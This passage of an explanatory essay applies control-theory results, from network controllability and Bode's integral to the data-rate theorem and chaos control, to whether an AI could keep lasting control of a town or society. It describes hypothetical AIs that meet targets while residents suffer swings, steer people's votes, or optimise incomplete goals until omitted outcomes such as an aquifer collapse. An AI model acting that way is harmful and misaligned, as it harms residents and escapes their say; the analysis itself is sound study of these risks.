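Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that for stable networks in which influence runs equally in both directions, the worst-case energy needed for control grows exponentially with network size if the number of control nodes is fixed. But if the number of control nodes grows in proportion to the network, the energy doesn't grow for some networks. Networks of loosely connected clusters can also be easier to control, because with enough control nodes the energy depends on the clusters and the links between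 them rather than on the size of the whole network.

*Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015) describes how the energy needed to control the same network varies dramatically with the direction in which the controller moves it. For example, an AI might easily make every farm in a valley a little richer, but find it almost impossible to make one farm richer while leaving its neighbours exactly as they were.

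### Asking for less

Target control means bringing only some of a network's nodes to chosen values. It is close to what people have in mind when they want an AI to secure a short list of conditions.

Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino (2016) found in *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* that the worst-case energy falls exponentially as the number of targets falls. In their smallest example, bringing all three nodes to chosen values took 382 units of energy, and bringing only one took 66.3. In their simulations of large networks, about half the nodes received an input, so the results don't show that an AI with only a few inputs could steer a large share of a society. *Energy Scaling with Control Distance in Complex Networks* (2018) reports that the energy also depends on how far the targets are from the nodes that receive the inputs, as the chain of businesses would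 suggest.

A controller can also need fewer inputs if it only has to control part of a system. *Target control of complex networks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes a network of seven nodes that takes three drivers to control completely, but only one to bring five of the nodes to chosen values. But in random networks with scattered targets, controlling a given share of the nodes took more than that share of the drivers needed for full control. Targets that were close together were easier to control.

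Gao and colleagues used three drivers to raise every node in the seven-node example from 0 to 10, with inputs that stayed in single figures and nodes that rose fairly directly. When they used one driver to raise only the five targets, the inputs reached the hundreds and some nodes swung by around a hundred before settling. All five targets reached 10, but the other two nodes ended up at other values, which the calculation did not constrain.

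An AI could make a calculation of this kind for a town and truthfully report that it had met every target on the promised date, even though the residents had lived through the swings along the way. To avoid the swings, the council would have to set limits on the whole path as well as the result, which would reduce the savings somewhat.

### A thousand disturbances and ten responses

Kalman's test applies to quantities that vary smoothly. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, instead counted distinct cases in his law of requisite variety.

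Suppose 1,000 different disturbances can hit the water supply, the AI has 10 possible responses, and every disturbance would lead to a different outcome if the AI always gave the same response. Each response can then produce a given outcome for only one disturbance, so the ten responses can produce that outcome for at most ten disturbances. The 1,000 disturbances must therefore lead to at least 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 different outcomes, even if the AI recognises every disturbance in advance and always chooses the best response. Wang and colleagues state the law in logarithms, so the division becomes a subtraction, and the variety left in the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the controller.

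The assumption that different disturbances lead to different outcomes often fails, and engineers design systems so that it does. A dam's spillway, for example, carries away any water above a certain height, so a hundred different storms can all leave the reservoir at that height without any response from the AI. Counting outcomes also leaves out how much they differ. If the 100 outcomes are all reservoir levels between 69 and 71 per cent, the council has no reason to object to any of them. Ashby's law rules out acceptable control only if there are more kinds of harmful disturbance than the responses and the surroundings can absorb together.

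Wang and colleagues argue that making an AI's model larger can't fully make up for a restricted set of actions. An AI with a hundred times the computing power still has ten responses if it has the same valves. It can combine three responses in a row to make 1,000 possible sequences, enough in principle to match 1,000 disturbances, and a more intelligent AI would be good at finding the right sequence. But this works only if no new disturbance arrives before the sequence is finished. If one arrives at every step, three steps bring a billion possible combinations of disturbances, and the AI is no better off. Chin and colleagues therefore count how often a system can intervene, as well as how powerfully, as part of its variety.

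### How much a measurement is worth

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd worked out how far information can improve control. Their paper *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) uses entropy as a measure of uncertainty, in bits. A system that is equally likely to be in either of two states has one bit of entropy, and one with eight equally likely states has three. Their main result is:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

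A controller with feedback can reduce uncertainty about the system by at most ΔH(open) + I(X; C). Here ΔH(open) is the most uncertainty that any controller could remove without observing the system, and I(X; C) is the information that the controller has about the system's state, X, when it chooses its action, C. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

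Suppose a valve is equally likely to be open or shut, and a controller can only leave it alone or switch it. If the controller acts without looking, the valve is still equally likely to be open or shut afterwards. If it looks first and switches the valve only when it is open, the valve always ends up shut. One bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty. A controller that could force the valve shut from either position wouldn't need to look.

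Suppose the aquifer could be in any of 1,024 equally likely conditions, which is 10 bits of uncertainty. If the AI can remove at most 3 bits by acting without measurements, and its measurements supply 4 bits, at least 3 bits remain. The AI is at least as unsure of the result as if there were eight equally likely conditions. A more intelligent AI can make fuller use of its measurements, but it can't get more information about the present state from them than they contain.

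*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) makes clear that this bound applies to a single action. An AI that keeps measuring can remove more uncertainty later, but an unstable system continually produces new uncertainty, so controlling it requires a minimum data rate.

An AI can remove uncertainty about an outcome without making the outcome good. For example, it could be very sure of the reservoir's level if it emptied the reservoir. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient. Their bound can show that an AI has too little information for a task, but an AI that meets the bound may still fail.

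A longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines controllability and observability in the same terms. A system is perfectly observable if no two states produce the same reading. It is perfectly controllable if, for any starting state and any possible result, some action is certain to produce that result despite noise. If a system is both, its controller can bring it to any state it chooses. No real aquifer or society meets either condition, but the definitions allow for degrees. Researchers could in principle measure how many bits a controller loses through poor sensors and how many through unreliable actions, and then spend money on reducing the greater loss.

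### Does a good controller need a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". People often repeat the title as a general truth about control. If it were true in the strongest sense, it would support Ellen's claim that the world is too complicated for an AI to model and therefore to control.

Conant and Ashby proved much less. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), their theorem covers only the simplest of the regulators that leave the least entropy in the outcomes. Such a regulator must be a "homomorphic image" of the system, which roughly means that each state of the system corresponds to one state of the regulator, though many system states can share the same one. By this standard, a thermostat with two settings can be a model of a room with trillions of air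 molecules. The theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly.

The simplicity condition is essential. Suppose two gates are equally good at relieving a flood, and the AI tosses a coin to decide which to open. It regulates the water as well as any controller could, but its actions no longer correspond to the state of the river, so it isn't a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. They showed that some of the best regulators are models, not that every good regulator is one.

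Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that does cover every good regulator, by changing what it means to have a model. They define a good regulator as something that, from at least some starting points, stays with its environment in a "good set" of acceptable states forever. Something meets this definition exactly when an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs about its environment, updating them as its sensors change, and always believing that its goal is being met. These beliefs can be as vague as "the temperature is somewhere between 19 and 25 degrees".

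The beliefs are part of the observer's description, and sometimes that description adds almost nothing. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which an observer can describe as believing that the door is open and will stay open. But nothing inside the doorstop changes, and there is little point in describing it this way. The same is true of a spillway. A detective, by contrast, has beliefs that change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must always start by building a model. Their own proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and they say it isn't obvious how to extend it to random ones.

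Neither theorem shows that an AI must fail just because its model is simpler than the world. The AI only has to tell apart the situations that require different actions. A whole town may present a very large number of these, but that number depends on the town and can't be derived from either theorem.

### Extending the AI's reach

Many of these limits apply to a controller with fixed equipment, and a capable AI could change its equipment. It could sink more test wells, add valves, or hire people to cut reeds. More inputs let it hold more quantities at chosen values and can greatly reduce the effort of moving a large network. More sensors supply information it could not get by reasoning alone. Knowledge helps less directly, by letting the AI work out which sensor is worth buying, which sequence of actions will work, and where a spillway would make a controller unnecessary. This is a strong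 objection to inferring permanent failure from a rank test failed today.

In a society, though, the nodes are people, so a new sensor may watch them and a new input may make them do things. These additions can make some outcomes impossible. The residents wanted a say in how the town shares its water, and an AI that could reliably steer their votes would take that say away. Better sensors and inputs also can't satisfy two demands that contradict each other.

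Whether an AI could reach most of the outcomes that matter to people therefore depends on facts about societies that aren't in Liu and colleagues' figures. Their maps show who is connected to whom, but they point out that for most real networks the strengths of the links are unknown, or known only roughly and changing over time. To measure how controllable a society is, researchers would have to intervene in it. For example, a region could randomly vary water prices, canal flows and subsidies between villages for several years, and record the effects on incomes, groundwater and confidence in the council. Researchers could then estimate how strongly each input moves each outcome, how long the effect lasts, and which outcomes the region can hold steady at the same time. They would also need to choose targets in advance and try to hold them, because people may behave differently once they know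 someone is steering them.

The most informative measurement would be how fast the effort of control grows with the number of outcomes. If controlling twice as many outcomes took about twice as many inputs, each used about as strongly as before, a capable agent could keep adding outcomes, and the case for lasting control would be much stronger. If each additional outcome doubled the effort, controlling a hundred outcomes would take about 10³⁰ times as much effort as controlling one, and an AI could control at most a few, however intelligent it was. Nobody appears to have made this measurement, even for one town.

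## How instability, delay and uncertainty limit every controller

Suppose the town's AI has all the sensors and valves it wants, and the whole water system passes Kalman's test. It still has to act in time, using readings that are slightly wrong, on problems that may be getting worse while it works. Control theorists have proved that these difficulties set a minimum error for any controller. Some of the proofs cover every rule for choosing actions, so they would apply to an AI far more intelligent than any person. Whether the proofs support Ellen depends on how large the minimum errors are and how closely a society resembles the systems in the proofs.

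The limits matter most in unstable systems, where a deviation causes further deviation. If a rumour spreads that the taps will run dry, residents fill their baths, the water pressure drops, and the rumour becomes easier to believe.

### Bode's integral

Feedback reduces some errors by making others worse, and the engineer Hendrik Bode worked out the exact trade-off. In *Respect the Unstable*, the first lecture given in Bode's honour, Gunter Stein (1989) complained that universities often taught this result badly, even though engineers were building more and more machines that could kill people if the controls failed.

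The result concerns a loop's sensitivity, which is the size of an error with feedback divided by its size without. A sensitivity of ½ means that feedback halves the error, and a sensitivity of 2 means that feedback doubles it. The answer depends on how quickly the disturbance rises and falls, so engineers calculate it separately for each frequency, ω. Bode's integral adds up the natural logarithm of the sensitivity, S, over all frequencies:

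∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the unstable growth rates)

If the system is stable without control, the right-hand side is zero. Halving the errors over one band of frequencies then means doubling them over another band of the same width, or raising them by about 7 per cent over a band ten times as wide. An AI that smooths out the seasonal swings in the reservoir will magnify some faster ones, perhaps those from one week to the next. If the system is unstable, the right-hand side is positive, so the increases in error must outweigh the reductions.

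In the printed version of the lecture, Stein (2003) calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares a control designer to someone digging a ditch. The digger can choose where to pile the dirt but can't get rid of it.

The designer cannot make the dirt negligible by spreading it thinly over very high frequencies. Stein explains that the loop would then have to respond with great precision at those frequencies, which no physical equipment does. Every loop has an available bandwidth, the highest frequency at which its sensors, computers and moving parts still behave roughly as the designer expects. Almost all the dirt has to fit below that frequency.

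### Balancing a stick

Stein's main example is a stick balanced upright on the hand. If all its weight is at the top, a small tilt grows at a rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the stick's length. A 1-metre stick has a rate of about 3.1 per second, so the tilt doubles in less than a quarter of a second. A 25-centimetre stick has a rate of about 6.3 per second, so the tilt doubles in half the time.

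The best a controller can do is spread the dirt evenly below the available bandwidth. Bode's integral then gives the lowest peak sensitivity that any controller can achieve:

peak = exp(π × growth rate ÷ available bandwidth)

Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second, or about two back-and-forth movements a second. At 12 radians per second, the lowest possible peak is about 2.3 for the long stick and 5.2 for the short one.

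A high peak leaves little room for error. Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* gives formulas for converting the peak into a safety margin. With a peak of 2.3, the loop is guaranteed to stay stable if its corrections are at most 79 per cent too strong or 31 per cent too weak. With a peak of 5.2, the guaranteed range shrinks to 24 per cent too strong or 16 per cent too weak. The loop may stay stable despite larger errors, but short sticks fall over because most people's hands aren't accurate enough to rely on that.

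A controller with ten times the bandwidth, 120 radians per second, could reduce the peaks to about 1.09 for the long stick and 1.18 for the short one. Balancing the short stick would be much easier for it than balancing the long one is for a person. The peak can never fall to 1, so the limit remains, but it hardly matters for a fast enough controller.

Faster thinking alone wouldn't achieve this, because bandwidth depends on the whole loop. In the hoarding example, suppose the amount of water people hoard grows by 10 per cent an hour and tankers take 24 hours to reach the town. By the time they arrive, hoarding has grown by a factor of 9.8, or 10.8 if the council first spends an hour deciding to send them. An AI that decided instantly would save only that hour. It would do far better to park tankers near the town beforehand or stop the pressure from dropping when people fill their baths.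 Stopping the pressure drop is like swapping the short stick for a long one.

### An aeroplane that was almost too unstable

The X-29 was an American research aeroplane with forward-swept wings. Its designers accepted some instability for better supersonic performance, but this choice made the plane much more unstable at lower speeds. In some conditions a small change in pitch grew at a rate of 6 per second, about as fast as the tilt of a one-foot stick balanced on end. Stein estimated the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second, mainly because the fuselage bent and the computers took only 80 readings a second.

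The designers also wanted the plane to follow commands well up to 3 radians per second, which made it more sensitive to disturbances at other frequencies. The lowest possible peak in sensitivity was therefore about exp((6π + 3) ÷ 40), or 1.7. Military rules required the loop to tolerate 45 degrees of extra lag, where 360 degrees is a full cycle, but the best controller that fitted Stein's calculation could tolerate only about 35. Several teams argued over whose design was at fault before they accepted that no design could meet the rule. The authorities relaxed it, and the X-29 made 374 test flights without an accident.

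Grauer, a NASA engineer, later checked this analysis against detailed computer models of the plane. The figure of 40 radians per second was about right, but Stein's explanation was wrong, because the fuselage didn't begin to bend noticeably until about 70. The limit came from how the motors that moved the control surfaces interacted with the control law. In one model, the usable bandwidth was about 16 radians per second until the designers added a component that anticipated changes in pitch, which raised it to 40. Bode's integral was 9.587 with and without this component, which means the component shifted the plane's sensitivity to disturbances to frequencies where it did less harm but didn't reduce the total.

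So the lowest possible peak depends partly on the designer's skill, even though the total amount of dirt doesn't. Grauer also found the method too imprecise for designing real controllers. For the X-59, a newer supersonic plane, it suggested poor safety margins, but a direct analysis of the plane's models showed they were acceptable. Engineers can't calculate this limit accurately even for a plane they have modelled at more than a thousand flight conditions, so we shouldn't expect a precise figure for a town.

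### Recovery from small disturbances only

Bode's integral assumes that the controller can push as hard as it needs to. Real equipment has limits, so an unstable system under control is only locally stable, meaning it recovers from small disturbances but not from large ones. Past a certain point, as with the safe set that ended at 8 units, the deviation grows faster than the controller's strongest push can reduce it, however intelligent the controller is.

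In Stein's simulation of the X-29, small pilot commands produced a large but harmless overshoot. Somewhat larger commands made the control surfaces move at their maximum speed, and a very small increase beyond that sent the plane out of control.

Something similar destroyed real aircraft. The Swedish Gripen fighter was about half as unstable as the X-29. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989 because its control surfaces couldn't move as fast as its computer commanded. Engineers rewrote the control laws, but another Gripen crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons. Their next redesign worked, and the plane went into production.

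Stein's most serious case is the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. At low power, more steam in the reactor strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. At the normal power of 3,200 megawatts, other effects outweighed this, and the rules prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts. While preparing for a test, the operators let the power drop to 30 megawatts and then raised it to 200 by pulling out control rods. They left only six to eight rods in the reactor, although the rules required at least 30, and they turned off several automatic shutdown circuits. When steam began to build up during the test, the controller inserted all the rods available to it at top speed. They could not slow the reaction enough in time, and the power rose to an estimated hundred times the reactor's capacity.

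Stein drew on a seminar about the accident but presented this simplified reading as his own. He estimated that the instability grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, about the rate at which a ten-foot stick tips over. A person can balance a stick that long, so the instability was not too fast to control. The controller failed because the operators had used up nearly all its ability to counteract the instability. An AI with better judgement would have kept the rods in and the shutdown circuits on, and according to Stein those circuits could still have saved the reactor quite late in the sequence. Intelligence is very useful before a system gets close to losing control, and those who think a capable agent could keep control for a very long time also expect it to be used then.

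Unstable systems also need a controller that never stops working. The best electronic equipment of Stein's time failed once in every 1,000 to 10,000 hours. Even at the lower rate, one set would have a 58 per cent chance of failing at least once in a year. Unlike a reservoir, which can go a day without control during a repair, an unstable aeroplane can't go a second. The X-29 therefore had three digital control channels, so that two could outvote a faulty one, plus three simpler backups in case all the digital channels had the same design error.

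### How far this applies to societies

Bode's integral is exact only for a system whose parts respond in fixed proportions that don't change over time. A society doesn't meet this condition, because people respond differently once they notice what the controller is doing. The version above also assumes one measured quantity and a controller that learns about a disturbance only from its effects. If the AI sees a drought forecast, it can fill the reservoir before the drought causes any error. *Control Capacity* (Ranade and Sahai, 2017) cites research on how advance knowledge of a disturbance can improve a loop's sensitivity.

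Most social deviations also stop growing eventually. People hoarding water stop when every bath is full, whereas the tilt in the stick equation grows forever. A deviation that has become too large to correct therefore doesn't always mean total loss, though the society may still settle in a terrible condition.

The comparison between how fast a problem grows and how fast a controller can respond carries over. Debts and soil salinity usually build up over years, so an AI that could act within weeks would have time to correct them. A panic can spread by phone in an afternoon, and even a very capable controller may then have to wait for lorries to arrive. A large disturbance can also overwhelm a limited response, as when a bank with enough cash to survive a small run fails in a large one.

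### How many bits control needs

The faster deviations grow in an unstable system, the more information a controller needs to keep up. Suppose the AI knows that a deviation is somewhere in a range 1 unit wide, and the deviation quadruples at each step. One step later, the range is 4 units wide. A one-bit message can identify which half of the range contains the deviation, which cuts the range to 2 units. With one such message per step, the range therefore doubles each step, whatever the AI does. Two bits per step would keep the range the same width, and three would halve it each time.

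This is the idea behind the data-rate theorem. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, state it for a linear system and a link that makes no errors. If R is the number of bits per step, and λ is the factor by which a deviation grows in one step without control, then stability requires:

R > Σ log₂ |λ|

The sum includes only the factors larger than 1 in size. If three deviations have growth factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.9, the first needs 1 bit per step and the second needs 0.58. The third shrinks by itself and needs none. The controller must therefore receive more than 1.58 bits per step, and no method of encoding the measurements or choosing the actions works with less.

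An AI with good sensors can usually meet this requirement easily. If a region had a thousand separate problems that each grew by 10 per cent a month, the AI would need at least about 138 bits of information a month, which is less than a short text message contains. The quantity of data is therefore not a good reason to think a society is too complex to control.

The requirement becomes harder to meet if the link is unreliable. Minero and colleagues let the data rate vary at random and found that a high average rate isn't enough. Suppose a deviation doubles at each step, and each message is either perfectly precise or lost. If a quarter or more of the messages are lost at random, the average squared deviation has no upper bound. Each loss quadruples the squared deviation, so long runs of losses, though rare, produce deviations large enough to keep the average growing.

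A link that sometimes delivers a wrong message also limits control. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that over a common class of noisy links, the chance of a deviation falls no faster than a power law as the deviation grows. Under one such law, a deviation ten times as large is only a hundred times as rare, so extreme deviations are much more common than under a bell curve.

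The AI may also be unsure how unstable the system is. In *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, Okano and Ishii (2018) calculated the minimum data rate for controllers that treat each reading separately and don't use later readings to refine earlier ones. If a growth factor is known to be 2, the minimum is 1 bit per step. If it could be anywhere between 1.65 and 2.35, the minimum is about 1.28 bits. That is slightly more than the 1.23 bits needed for a factor known to be 2.35, so the controller needs more data when it is unsure of the factor than when it knows the factor is at the top of the range. If the factor could be off by 1 or more in either direction, no data rate is enough for this class of controllers. A controller that learned from its whole history might do better.

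Societies don't fit the theorem's linear model, but *Topological Feedback Entropy and Nonlinear Stabilization* (Nair, Evans and colleagues, 2004) extended it to nonlinear systems. To bring such a system to a chosen resting point and hold it there, the controller needs the same number of bits, calculated from the growth factors close to that point. The theorem is therefore relevant to a society that is near some condition people want to maintain. Even then, the bits have to be relevant to that condition. The AI can't learn from ten million meter readings a day whether the residents still trust the council, and a yearly yes-or-no referendum gives it at most one bit a year about that.

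### When the system changes at random

Learning can't overcome some kinds of uncertainty. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, considered a system with a single quantity, x, and a controller that chooses an input, u:

next x = ax + bu

The number a is how much the deviation grows by itself, and b is how strongly the input affects it. Both change at random at every step, and we assume they are independent of each other and of everything that came before. The controller knows x exactly and knows the averages and variances of a and b, but it has to choose u before it learns that step's values of a and b.

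Writing E for an average, the average square of the next deviation is:

E[a²]x² + 2E[a]E[b]xu + E[b²]u²

The controller wants the value of u that makes this as small as possible, which is:

u = −x E[a]E[b] ÷ E[b²]

Putting this back into the first expression gives the best possible result:

x² × (Var(a) + E[a]² Var(b) ÷ E[b²])

The second term in the brackets can't be negative, so the mean square is multiplied by at least Var(a), the variance of a, at each step. If Var(a) is above 1, the mean square grows without limit. If it is exactly 1, the mean square stays level at best, and any additional disturbance accumulates without limit. The calculation allowed u to be any number, so this is true of every control rule. The controller also can't do better later by accepting a worse result now, because the same minimum multiplier applies from every starting point.

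Var(a) doesn't depend on the average growth. If b is known and fixed, the controller can cancel the average growth completely, whether it is 2 or 200, but it can't cancel the unknown part of a. *Stochastic Control with Affine Dynamics and Extended Quadratic Costs (2018)* reproduces the result numerically, showing that the lowest achievable cost goes to infinity when either a or b varies too much.

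Learning doesn't help because the AI already knows the exact probabilities, and past values of a contain no information about the next one. If a were unknown but constant, the AI could calculate it after a single step and control the system easily from then on. Learning would also help if the AI could observe something that helped predict the next value. Suppose Var(a) is 1.44, so the mean square grows by at least 44 per cent a step. If the AI found an indicator that explained half of this variance, 0.72 would remain, and with b known, the mean square would shrink.

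Acting more often can also help. Suppose a yearly growth factor with an average of 1 and a variance of 1.44 is the product of twelve independent monthly factors, each with an average of 1. Each monthly factor has a variance of only about 0.08. A controller that acts once a year can't keep the mean square bounded, but one that acts every month easily can, if it knows the effect of its actions.

#### Typical results and average results

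The mean square can grow without bound even when the controller does well in most runs. Suppose b is fixed and known, and a follows a bell curve with a variance of 1.44. If the controller uses the best rule above, the mean square grows by a factor of almost 1,500 in twenty steps. But in a typical run, the deviation shrinks several thousandfold. A few runs with very large deviations account for the whole increase in the average.

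Ranade and Sahai therefore treat the mean square as one of several definitions of stability. The weakest requires only that the logarithm of the deviation stay bounded on average, and the strongest requires that the deviation always stay within a bound. A system can be stable by one definition but not by another. For the aquifer, the mean square is a better warning than the typical result because it reflects the rare, very bad runs.

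#### Uncertain actions and uncertain readings

Even if a never changes, uncertainty about b can make control impossible. Ranade and Sahai measure the reliability of an action in bits, as its "control capacity", which must exceed the logarithm of the growth factor. If the effect of an action varies with a standard deviation of half its average, the controller can keep the mean square bounded for growth factors up to about 2.2. If the standard deviation equals the average, the limit drops to about 1.4. If an action is equally likely to help or to do the same amount of harm, the formula for u gives zero, so the controller does best by not acting.

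An AI can raise its control capacity by finding out in advance how well an action will work. If the effect of raising the water price depends on whether farmers have already sown their crops, asking them first is an easy way to improve control.

Ding, Peres and colleagues (2016), in *When Multiplicative Noise Stymies Control*, studied a controller whose actions are reliable but whose every reading is the true value multiplied by a fresh random number. They proved that if the system grows fast enough, the chance of keeping the deviation within any given bound falls to zero over time, whatever rule the controller uses. This is worse than an unbounded mean square, because typical runs fail too.

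They also tested a more complicated rule, which did only slightly better. With an error as large as the average reading, the best linear rule works up to a growth factor of √2, or about 1.4142. A non-linear rule that also remembered the previous reading raised this to 1.4158. Some other rule may do better, since nobody has found the exact limit.

#### Is society that unpredictable?

The threshold requires a great deal of unpredictability. For Var(a) to reach 1, a deviation must be multiplied, in the time the controller takes to respond, by a factor whose standard deviation is at least 1. That might happen early in a war or a financial panic, but farm incomes in a valley don't normally change that unpredictably from month to month. In most other cases, social changes have causes that an AI could study, and one period resembles the next, which violates the assumption of independence.

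Uncertainty about b is probably the more serious problem. Governments often don't know how strongly people will respond to a policy, and sometimes they get the direction wrong. An AI could run trials to measure the response, but the response might change once people heard about the trials. If it changed faster than the AI could measure it, the AI would be in the position that Athans and colleagues describe, even if no one was choosing at random.

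### Predicting chaos and controlling it

Chaos severely limits forecasts, but a controller may still be able to control a system that nobody can forecast. So chaos may not prevent an AI from keeping control, although Ellen gives it as one reason an AI couldn't.

Nair and colleagues use a simple chaotic system called the tent map. At each step, a number between 0 and 1 doubles if it is at most ½, and otherwise becomes twice its distance from 1. A small error in the starting value also doubles at each step. If the AI measures the number to within 0.001, after ten steps the error is as large as the whole range and the forecast is useless. Measuring it a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten steps. In general, the forecast lasts for about log₂(1 ÷ initial error) steps, so each doubling of precision adds one step.

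Now suppose the AI wants to hold the number at ⅔. The tent map already leaves ⅔ where it is, because twice its distance from 1 is ⅔ again. But a deviation d from ⅔ becomes −2d at the next step, so the number soon drifts away. The AI can add a small push, u, at each step:

next d = −2d + u

The AI measures d and sets u to twice the measurement. If each measurement is off by at most 0.001, the next deviation and every one after it will be at most 0.002, and the pushes never need to exceed 0.006. The AI can therefore hold the system near ⅔ forever by changing it by less than 1 per cent of its range at each step, even though measurements from the same instrument let it forecast the system only ten steps ahead.

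The AI corrects each error while it is still small, so it doesn't need a long forecast. The data-rate theorem implies that holding the number close to ⅔ takes just over 1 bit of information per step. Nair and colleagues point out that the AI needs no information merely to keep the number between 0 and 1, because the number never leaves that range anyway.

Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke set out a general method of this kind in 1990. A chaotic system contains many repeating patterns that it never follows for long because they are unstable. The controller picks one, waits until the system comes close to it, and then makes small adjustments to keep the system there. In the tent map, the number would come within 0.002 of ⅔ about once every 250 steps on average, so the AI wouldn't need a large push even at the start.

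In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun applied a related idea to a simplified model of the atmosphere whose path traces the two wings of a butterfly. Left alone, the model switches between the wings at irregular times. They ran short forecasts from imperfect observations and nudged the model whenever a forecast showed a switch coming. Small nudges were enough to keep it on the chosen wing because the model is so sensitive to small changes, which is also why long forecasts of it fail.

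These methods require frequent measurements, a good model of what the system will do next, and an action that reliably pushes it in the right direction. The butterfly model has three variables, while the real atmosphere has an enormous number and may have too many unstable directions for a controller to track and correct them all. Small pushes are also enough only when the target is a pattern that the system could already follow. Holding the tent map at 0.6, for example, would require a push of −0.2 at every step, because the map would otherwise send 0.6 to 0.8.

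It isn't clear that societies are chaotic in this sense, and nobody has equations for a town nearly as good as those for the weather. If an AI could steer a society with small pushes, everyone else's small pushes would affect it too. In the tent map, a stranger who added as much as 0.05 to the number at each step would force the AI to use pushes of up to about 0.11, and the number could still be as far as 0.052 from ⅔. To do better, the AI would have to predict the stranger's push or prevent it.

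## What happens to outcomes left out of the controller's goals

Even if the town's AI copes with delay and noise and keeps everything on the council's list within bounds, outcomes missing from the list could improve, get worse or stay the same. Bode's trade-off doesn't determine which, because it concerns errors at different frequencies, not different outcomes. Target control doesn't constrain where nodes without targets end up. Under a theorem about AI goals, the missing outcomes turn out badly, but the theorem applies to an AI that pushes the outcomes on its list as far as they will go.

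### Nine units of water

Suppose the town has 9 units of water a day. The AI sends a units to homes and b units to farms, and lets c units soak into the ground, where they keep salt out of the aquifer. The residents value the result at:

ln a + ln b + ln c

Because of the logarithms, each extra unit adds less value than the one before, and the total value falls without limit as any one quantity approaches zero. An equal split gives the highest possible value, 3 ln 3, or about 3.3.

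Now suppose the council forgets the aquifer and tells the AI to maximise ln a + ln b. Any water that soaks into the ground counts for nothing, so the AI keeps moving it to the homes and farms:

| Aquifer | Homes and farms, each | AI's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 0.1 | 4.45 | 2.99 | 0.68 |
| 0.001 | 4.4995 | 3.01 | −3.90 |

As c approaches zero, the AI's score levels off at about 3.01 and the true value falls towards minus infinity. By the third row, the AI has made 97 per cent of the available improvement and the true value is still above zero. The loss becomes unlimited only as the AI pursues the last 3 per cent. An AI that stopped once its score was good enough would do much less damage, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several proposals to limit how hard an AI optimises.

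### The theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot has a goal that includes only J of them, where J < L. The person always prefers more of each attribute. The attributes compete for shared resources, so lowering any one leaves room to raise another. Each has a lowest possible value. The robot's score rises with every attribute in its goal, and the robot eventually raises that score as high as possible.

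The paper's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state under these conditions, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in its goals. That would increase its score, so the state would not be final.

That isn't always harmful. If the residents valued the water at a + b + c, the total would be 9 however the AI divided it. If a law reserved 1 unit for the aquifer, the true value would fall only to 2.77. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss is unlimited. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is either impossible or unacceptable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The true value then ends up below any level the person names, whatever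 optimisation method the AI uses.

Outcomes can improve before they get worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that aims for advertising revenue, engagement quality, diverse content and community well-being, but ranks posts by only the first two. Total value rises at first, then falls below where it started, and the same happens with any other pair of attributes. In the town, suppose 7 units soak into the ground at the start and homes and farms get 1 each. The true value starts at 1.95, and the AI raises it to 3.30 before it begins to do harm, so a short trial would show only the improvement.

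The paper's conclusion depends mostly on its assumptions, as a peer reviewer complained in the reports published by NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper. For example, the assumption about resources rules out cases where an outcome left out of the controller's goals helps one that is included.

The theorem also doesn't cover goals that the AI can finish, such as the council's original order for the reservoir. But such a goal protects the omitted outcomes only if finishing it leaves enough resources for them. Suppose the AI has 9 units of water and must supply fixed amounts to homes and farms. If they need 3 units each, 3 are left for the aquifer, but if they need 4.5 each, nothing is left.

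A goal can also be slightly wrong without omitting anything. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that however small the error allowed in a goal, some version of the goal within that margin would be catastrophic to pursue. But the version constructed in the proof is "not particularly natural", and according to the paper, most natural goals that meet a strict enough standard will probably work well.

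### Levees and forest fires

Ecologists had a similar worry long before anyone applied it to AI. Holling and Meffe (1996) argue in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* that managers who reduce an ecosystem's natural variation make it less resilient to outside shocks. People also come to depend on the control and demand more of it, while ignoring the ecosystem's underlying decline.

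Suppose a river floods a plain once every ten years and destroys the 50 houses there. The town builds a levee that stops every flood except the kind that comes once a century. People feel safe, and the plain fills up with 1,000 houses. The levee works as designed, but average losses rise from 5 houses a year to 10, and the worst flood destroys twenty times as many houses as before. With only 300 houses on the plain, average losses would have fallen to 3 a year. Whether the levee is a good idea depends on how many houses people build behind it, which its designers weren't controlling.

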